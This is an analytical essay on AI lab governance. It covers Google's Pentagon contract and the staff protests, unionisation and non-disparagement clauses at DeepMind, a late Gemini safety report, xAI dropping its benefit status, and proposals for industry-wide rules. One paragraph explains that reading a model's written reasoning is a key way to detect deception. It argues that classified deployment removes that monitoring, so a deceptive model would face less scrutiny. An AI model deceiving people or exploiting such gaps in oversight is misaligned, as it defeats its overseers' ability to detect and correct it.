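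Hassabis told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. Those are serious reasons for changing a policy. But he also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles," because the fundamental idea had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. That claim is hard to reconcile with deleting two explicit prohibitions. Turner objects that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

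The change also made it harder for staff to hold Google to its word. Anyone can check whether a company has broken a promise not to build weapons, but a company that promised only to weigh benefits against harms can defend almost any contract by saying it did so.

Google has still turned down some work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its proposal had been accepted. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. So the review process had some influence even without a written ban, at least where the military use was obvious from the contract.

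### The campaign against the Pentagon contract

When Turner started his campaign in early 2026, he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because in his view a few stars who are hard to replace drive progress at an AI lab. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and DeepMind as an organization.

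About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their "basic red lines" on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean did not publicly oppose a Google deal, but in March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Defense Department. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more wary of Google. They remembered that the company had walked away from Project Maven after the 2018 protest, and worried that it might do so again.

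Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms. It required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to profile people not already under investigation. A review body reporting to the chief scientist would advise on contracts, and Google would have to tell its AI staff each year about any cases where it had overruled that body. Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. According to Turner, they never answered him.

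In late April more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, disclose the company's existing Defense Department contracts, and create a permanent ethics board with employees on it. The signatories included over 18 senior staff, some of them vice presidents, according to Quartz (2026).

Within days, news broke that Google had signed. Under the contract, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner considers these terms weaker than OpenAI's. A Google spokeswoman quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) said the company was proud to support national security and remained committed to the consensus against those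 two uses.

The contract may also weaken a technical safeguard. One of the best ways to catch a model deceiving people is to read its written reasoning, and Turner expects any credible safety argument from DeepMind to depend heavily on this. Classified systems are cut off from Google's own network, so Google's staff can't read the model's reasoning there. Unless the military trains people to do it, a deceptive model would face less scrutiny than in ordinary commercial use, while having access to powerful decision-makers.

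Turner resigned, and by summer he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director of Android security. Dean stayed. Turner concludes that Dean never threatened to quit, because a threat would have won at least some binding terms. This reasoning assumes the theory it is supposed to support. If Dean did threaten to leave and Google signed anyway, even its most valuable researcher could not have stopped the contract. Turner acknowledges that readers can't verify his account of private conversations.

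### A union and a lifetime ban on criticism

Some DeepMind staff in London had already decided petitions were not enough and started to form a union. In the spring of 2026, 98% of voting members of the Communication Workers Union supported asking Google to recognize it, according to Fortune (2026). Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize", meaning no ballot of the whole workforce. It rejected the request in May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The organizers wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge and stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI.

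The talks went badly, and on November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a binding ballot of about 1,000 staff. Earlier that month, Google had agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit inside its British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes that concession to a new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces, so Parliament did more to bring it about than the protests did.

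Winning the ballot would not settle the dispute over military work. The organizers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), Google argues that employees can negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. Google is probably right about what the law requires, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. But a recognized union would have regular access to management and could keep asking for the right to refuse projects.

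The staff made faster progress on a different issue. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, resigned in October 2026 after losing faith in the company over its US and Israeli military contracts. In a farewell letter quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she urged her colleagues to "stay human". Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, had resigned earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon was using its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report.

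Liguori also revealed that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, and she criticized it anyway. Colleagues found similar clauses in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that by early November, Google had removed the lifetime ban from contracts for new hires, and an executive had told staff that the company did not apply it to former employees. The staff wanted the clause removed from existing contracts too, because a later manager could ignore an executive's assurance. Steinhorn reported that by December the company was considering amending those as well.

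OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism within days of the ban becoming public in 2024. Google took longer to change, but the timing makes it very likely that Liguori's disclosure was the cause.

### A late safety report

Google has also signed commitments with governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other AI companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in those assessments. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a safety report. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google would not say directly whether it had submitted the model to American or British government testers.

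The first report came out almost a month after the release and did not mention outside testing. On April 28 Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, concluded in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and a background document that Google had violated the spirit of the first promise and the letter of the second.

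The group has the better case on the second. The words "if at all" would have let Google comply by saying that no government had tested the model, so Google could break the promise only by saying nothing. It might have defended its silence by citing another clause, which let companies withhold sensitive commercial information in some cases. But a yes or no seems unlikely to have revealed any such information.

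That August, 60 British legislators, including former defense secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI had organized the letter, and its members wrote to their own representatives for support. The letter drew much more attention to the dispute, but Google had made its known additions to the report four months earlier. Press questions are a more plausible cause of those additions, although Google may have planned to publish the report anyway.

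No country enforced the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53 has since turned part of them into law, requiring large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to describe the role of outside evaluators. If a developer doesn't publish this report, campaigners can now ask the state attorney general to act.

### Hunger strikes outside the labs

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic immediately stop developing frontier AI. Trazzi asked only that Hassabis publicly commit to releasing no new frontier models if the other labs made the same commitment. Neither company responded immediately, according to Particle's *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*.

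Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that the other two planned to continue. Months later, in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, Trazzi pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and to support from DeepMind employees. These are signs of attention, but he did not identify any decision that changed at either company.

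Mikhail Samin, a skeptic on the same forum, argued that a hunger strike can work only if the target could realistically give in, and that no AI company would stop because a few outsiders were fasting. His argument fits Reichstadter's demand better than Trazzi's, because Trazzi wanted a conditional promise that would have required no action from Google until its competitors joined. AI company employees did call for work on a coordinated slowdown the following July, but OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier is a much more likely reason than a fast ten months before.

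### xAI drops its legal duty

Elon Musk's xAI started with a stronger legal commitment than Google has ever had. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation that would "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an annual outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

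By May 9, 2024, xAI had given up its benefit corporation status without announcing it. Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was still pending at the time. As late as May 2025, his lawyer described xAI as a benefit corporation in court papers. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the change came to light that year when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit Tyler Whitmer founded, found the state filings and CNBC reported them. The group accused xAI of using the status for publicity. The company had never published an impact report and did not answer reporters' questions.

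Public exposure did not lead xAI to restore its status as a benefit corporation. It had already merged with Musk's social network, X, without doing so, and in February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, his rocket company. SpaceX later signed a Pentagon agreement similar to Google's. A benefit corporation's owners can decide to make it an ordinary company, and no charity has a claim on its assets. xAI could therefore end its public-benefit duty with a filing, which went unnoticed for about a year, whereas OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general before it could change its structure.

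### Why some demands succeeded

| Demand | What critics could point to | Who applied the pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Project Maven (2018) | A known contract | About 4,000 Google staff | Google left and wrote its principles |
| Publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety tests (2025) | A signed commitment and a missing report | Reporters, then PauseAI and 60 legislators | A late report that named no outside testers |
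| Pause if other labs do (2025) | No promise by Google | Two hunger strikers at DeepMind | No immediate response |
| Refuse classified military work (2026) | A pledge that Google had withdrawn | More than 600 Google staff | Google signed |
| End lifetime bans on criticism (2026) | The contracts themselves | An engineer who resigned, then dozens of colleagues | Google changed contracts for new hires |

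In the disputes over the safety report and the ban on criticism, it helped that critics only had to compare a specific document with what Google had done, and that anyone could see the problem. If the Pentagon uses Gemini in a way that most DeepMind researchers would reject, the researchers will probably never find out, so they can't organize against it.

The campaigners have power mainly because skilled staff are scarce. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry a lot about losing researchers. That may explain why managers have been cautious with the union and quick to revisit old contracts. But so far only a few people have left over military work, and they left months apart, so Google has never had to choose between keeping a contract and keeping a large part of the Gemini team.

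How much a company loses by giving in seems to matter more than any of this. Google could publish a report or delete a clause without losing a customer. Project Maven was an exception, because Google gave up real business even though it had broken no written rule. But in 2018 the government had not threatened to punish companies that refused. By April 2026 Google had seen the Defense Department try to cut Anthropic off from military suppliers, and several competitors were ready to accept the same terms. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, had already speculated that Google withdrew its weapons pledge out of fear of the Trump administration, though he said he had no inside information.

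Turner thinks an early refusal by Google could have brought OpenAI and Anthropic together and made all three harder to punish. He concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway.

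## Is a locked mission worth having?

OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before changing its structure, while Google and xAI dropped their commitments freely, so a binding mission makes some difference. Scholars disagree about whether that difference is worth having. Some argue the people who guard a mission can damage it. Others think legal structures are too weak to withstand investors, that a company's leaders matter more than its structure, or that only rules covering every company can work.

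### The Ben & Jerry's case

OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors but let people those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, argued in May 2026 that this is risky because such guardians answer to nobody. Investors can replace an ordinary director who makes a costly mistake, but a guardian who misjudges what the mission requires can carry on until both the investors and the mission have suffered. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble".

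They found only one earlier company with a similar arrangement. In 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. To close the deal, Unilever gave nine of the eleven seats on the Ben & Jerry's board to independent directors, who alone could choose and remove one another. Unilever ran the finances and operations, while the directors protected the "social mission" and the brand's integrity.

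For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the businessman who made and sold the ice cream in Israel, because they opposed sales in the West Bank. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to serve the West Bank, so the directors could end sales there only by leaving Israel.

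Unilever suffered most of the backlash. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion value. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) put the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The directors also failed to stop the sales. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, and in 2025 it spun off its whole ice cream business.

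The figures probably exaggerate the harm the directors did. Unilever had published disappointing results at about the same time, and Fried and Reiter's source for the fall in its shares is a news story whose headline attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. By Gioino's count, the states sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of the company's value. In a later settlement, the directors won Unilever's promise of $5 million for human rights groups and at least ten years of payments to Palestinian almond farmers. The arrangement had also been useful before 2021. The board said its objections had stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008.

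Fried and Reiter's other example is the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Fried told Gioino that its members "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers who cared most about safety left. He is right about Altman and most of the directors, but it is harder to blame the board for the researchers' departures, because OpenAI's Superalignment team was already short of computing power before the dismissal.

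### Guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's trust as it stood in May 2026, when a large enough majority of stockholders could abolish it and remove the directors it had chosen. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect any company that installs guardians in future to include one. Trustees who know that investors can remove them should avoid reckless decisions but could still push the company toward caution. Funding the company would also be less risky for investors. Gioino notes that when Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found their own companies, neither installed guardians.

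A guardian matters most when a model is both dangerous and very profitable, which is also when investors will object most strongly. Fried expects that in such a case "the guardians will back off". If they do, they will have protected the mission only when little profit was at stake. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and that they don't know whether guardians nobody can remove are good for society. Their argument is therefore much stronger as advice to investors than as a reason for the public to want a weaker lock. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

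Anthropic's share offering has since apparently moved the power to strip the trustees of their powers from investors to the founders and employees. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who gets to say no when the company's commercial interests and its mission conflict. Trustees who want to keep their powers now have to worry about the managers they are supposed to check. That gives investors little of the protection Fried and Reiter wanted for them, and it doesn't make the trust more independent.

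Ben & Jerry's guardians were also easier for a determined owner to remove than they had seemed. When the ice cream business became a separate company in late 2025, its new parent rewrote the bylaws to add a nine-year term limit that counted past service. This forced out the chair and two other directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The former directors went to court over the changes, which may yet be overturned.

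Three companies are also a small sample, and one of them has not failed. Fried and Reiter leave out firms such as Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundations have aims that rarely conflict with profit. Foundation-owned companies are common in parts of Europe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, cites research that found them fairly profitable and suggested they can keep to a mission. They seem to keep to it better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers.

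Fried and Reiter have a good reason to treat AI labs differently, since safety can conflict with profit much more sharply at a lab than at a chocolate maker. But the research suggests that separating guardians from management would also improve them. OpenAI could start with its two boards, which share nine directors.

If the guardians at both labs have erred since 2023, it seems to have been by doing too little. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has asked for delays that nobody resisted, and Anthropic's trustees did not stop the company from dropping its promise to pause even if other labs did not.

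### Are the structures too weak?

The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque examined Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, a public-interest AI research group. The three companies make similar promises under different legal structures, so if structure had much effect, they should behave differently when the mission becomes expensive. Lévesque compared each company's structure with its conduct as it raised more capital, and concluded that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market".

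Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit that conclusion. Google dropped its weapons pledge, OpenAI removed its profit caps and Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause, although the three had different legal forms. But OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business, partly because two officials could have sued. Lévesque's comparison supports the view that no structure has been strong enough, but it doesn't show that all of them are equally weak.

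The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call their theory of why companies give up their scruples "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company and plans to raise its profits by running it less responsibly. Even shareholders who dislike the plan sell, because each has too few votes to stop the takeover by refusing. Boards expect this and drop the scruples themselves, to keep the share price high and bidders away. The company can therefore end up behaving worse than most of its owners would like.

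When the *Harvard Law Review* published its chapter in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with no scattered shareholders to persuade. The chapter therefore traces the drift to "superstakeholders", the indispensable employees and suppliers who own a share of the company's future profits. Workers who earn only a salary have reason to prefer caution, because they can lose their job if a gamble fails. Equity adds a large reward if the gamble succeeds. Between two share sales about a year apart, OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion. Altman once told an interviewer that Microsoft could paralyze OpenAI's work by cutting off its access to Microsoft's servers.

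*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2025) similarly argues that giving formal control to people committed to safety does little to limit the informal influence of investors, founders and large technology companies. This criticism applies well to Anthropic's new share classes. The founders' 50.1% of the vote blocks the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales described, but it doesn't reduce the company's dependence on its staff or on Amazon's and Google's money. Still, shareholders don't always put their financial interests first. Anthropic's employees own shares too, and they largely supported its refusal of the Defense Department's terms.

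People who think the structures are too weak have proposed several repairs. The chapter considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and whoever measured it would decide what everyone earns. A three-year share plan also does nothing about harm that appears decades later, although this matters less if Altman is right that AGI is months away.

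The chapter also discusses two unusual kinds of debt. A company would not have to repay the first kind if it met its social goals. The second would pay low interest and turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. With either kind, profit-minded shareholders would lose money if the company drifted from its mission. Private startups could not sell such debt to ordinary people who care about the mission, but Anthropic could now try.

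Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, wants states to make public benefit corporations (PBCs) write specific, measurable goals into their governing documents, publish detailed annual reports and submit to independent audits. Marquis also proposes a chief ethics officer with the power to halt products. The article complains that companies use PBC status to look accountable, and gives xAI as an example. xAI had quietly given up the status more than a year before the article appeared, which strengthens the complaint.

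Lévesque puts more weight on what advocates can do once the labs go public. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the notice announcing the comparison, points to shareholder activism and to the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. A company that tells investors its models are safe when its own tests suggest otherwise could face a lawsuit. The Ben & Jerry's precedent is discouraging, though. Unilever's shareholders sued because they thought it had hidden the risks of the Israel decision, but a court dismissed the case because they had not shown that the company meant to mislead them.

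Securities law protects people who own shares, not people whom an AI system might harm. A lab could comply by warning investors that it may put growth ahead of safety. Activist shareholders also have few votes, at least at Anthropic, where public shareholders normally can't outvote the founders. Going public will probably make the labs more open about their risks, but that alone won't make them take fewer risks.

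### Do leaders matter more than legal form?

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract published on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that a locked mission is worth having, relying on the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. Goldblatt notes that Delaware's public benefit corporation law was designed to let businesses add a public aim, whereas OpenAI began with a mission and adopted the form to make profit legitimate. A rule meant to protect directors who give up profit for the mission now also protects those who do the opposite.

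In Goldblatt's view, OpenAI's safeguards cause real friction but are triggered by the wrong events. Commercial pressure can build for years without producing a decision that a committee has to approve, and a government can make demands that no company can refuse. OpenAI had the most elaborate safeguards in the industry when the Defense Department made its demands, but it did not visibly resist. Anthropic's chief executive refused, although the company had fewer safeguards. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

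That is a lot to infer from two companies in one dispute. OpenAI announced its agreement after the government had shown how it would punish a refusal, and the companies had different staff and customers. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's strongest safeguards applied, because they cover decisions on safety and security, which may not include selling a model to the military. So the episode may have exposed a gap in what the safeguards cover, without testing whether they work.

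Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* draws the opposite lesson from the same events. It argues that Anthropic resisted because its structure puts the mission at the center of the business, while OpenAI has become mainly a source of income for a charity. Both explanations fit the facts. The two companies had different leaders and different structures, so comparing them can't show how much each mattered. Anthropic's founders also designed its structure and hired people who shared their views, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

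Comparing decisions made by one company under one leader is more informative. In the same week, Anthropic refused the Defense Department and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its leader and structure were the same for both decisions, so neither can explain why it held firm on only one. A leader's conviction, like a legal structure, apparently gives way when the company stands to lose enough.

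A lab's corporate structure also determines which leaders can act on their convictions. Dario Amodei could refuse the Pentagon on Anthropic's behalf, but Demis Hassabis could not do so for Google because he runs only one of its divisions.

Roosevelt Forward's *Beyond Statements* warns that values which depend only on a leader's commitment can disappear when the leadership or the political climate changes, and cites companies that abandoned their diversity programs. It contrasts them with the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which became a PBC in 2015 and has kept that legal duty through changes of leadership. Kickstarter never had to raise tens of billions of dollars, so this is only modest evidence for a frontier lab. Fried similarly says that a governance arrangement has to work under future leaders who may be less agreeable than the present ones. He was warning about guardians, but the point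 applies just as well to chief executives.

### Rules for every company

If one lab holds back alone, others can take its customers and its place at the frontier. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its unilateral pause. A rule for every company would remove that disadvantage, and even a lab with greedy investors and a weak board would have to comply. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes similarly that citizens who believe AI seriously threatens society should not leave private companies to solve the problem.

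The labs' leaders now say they want common rules too. At a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a commitment they called "morally binding". According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority can receive reports or punish anyone. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading companies as creating a national system to govern themselves.

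In November, Amodei proposed something much stronger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under this plan, the law would require:

- risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models
- independent evaluators working inside the labs
- government power to stop a dangerous training run
- a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one

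Amodei does not support a general pause. At the end of the month, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want labs to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

Such limits need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the idea but criticized the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Rewarding a model for completing tasks can make it much better at them without making it much better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity could therefore push labs toward that kind of training,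 and their models could become more dangerous without reaching the limit.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He was accusing large companies of asking for rules that will keep smaller ones out. Critics with very different politics share the suspicion. In September, Scott argued in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) that two apparently opposed letters from the AI industry led to the same future.

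Some parts of Amodei's plan deserve the charge more than others. Anthropic can easily afford evaluators and tests that might ruin a startup, unless the rules exempt companies whose models are far from the frontier. Officials with the power to block training could also use it against newcomers. But the waiting period would set the leader back the most, since it applies to whoever has just built a much stronger model, and competitors could use the time to catch up. OpenAI's proposal is easier for the largest labs to control. If they set the limits and decide what counts as a good safeguard, they can choose terms that favor them.

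Common rules also depend on a government that wants to enforce them. In February the US government punished the one lab that insisted on limits to military use, and seven months later the US president endorsed a commitment with no enforcement. California has done more by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but even California's law, SB 53, gave the company a reason to promise less in writing.

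Acting alone also doesn't always hurt a lab. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly after it refused the Defense Department, and OpenAI paused some of its training for a few weeks in 2026 and remained among the leading labs. The argument for common rules is much stronger for long delays, which no lab has yet tried.

### What evidence would decide between these views?

Some of these views are compatible. Someone who thinks legal structures are too weak can also support rules for the whole industry, and Lévesque and Goldblatt both doubt that structure decides much. The sharpest disagreement is over what happens when a guardian's decision costs investors a lot of money. Fried and Reiter fear a revolt that leaves the mission worse off, while Lévesque's conclusion implies that the guardian will back down before any revolt.

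Suppose the SSC held back OpenAI's best model for three months. If staff and investors forced its release and the committee lost its powers, that would be another example of Fried and Reiter's double trouble. If the committee dropped its objection after a few difficult meetings, the structure would look too weak. If the delay held and OpenAI used the time to fix a serious danger, that would be the best evidence yet for locking in a mission.

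Some of this evidence may already exist in the SSC's records. The records should show which models the committee delayed, for how long and at what cost to the company. California's lawyers can ask about this at their regular meetings with OpenAI, and the state's lawsuit may make some of it public.

A chief executive's departure would help show whether leaders matter more than structure, if the legal arrangements stayed the same. If OpenAI became noticeably more or less careful under Altman's successor, that would support Goldblatt's view. A change of leaders at Anthropic will be harder to interpret, because the founders' special share disappears once too few of them remain, so its leadership and structure may change together.

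The case for common rules would be easiest to judge after a strict law had applied to every lab for a few years. If Google and xAI then behaved as carefully as OpenAI and Anthropic, a locked mission would add little. The labs' lobbying when such a bill is close to passing will provide earlier evidence, especially whether Anthropic still supports the waiting period when it has a much stronger model ready to use.
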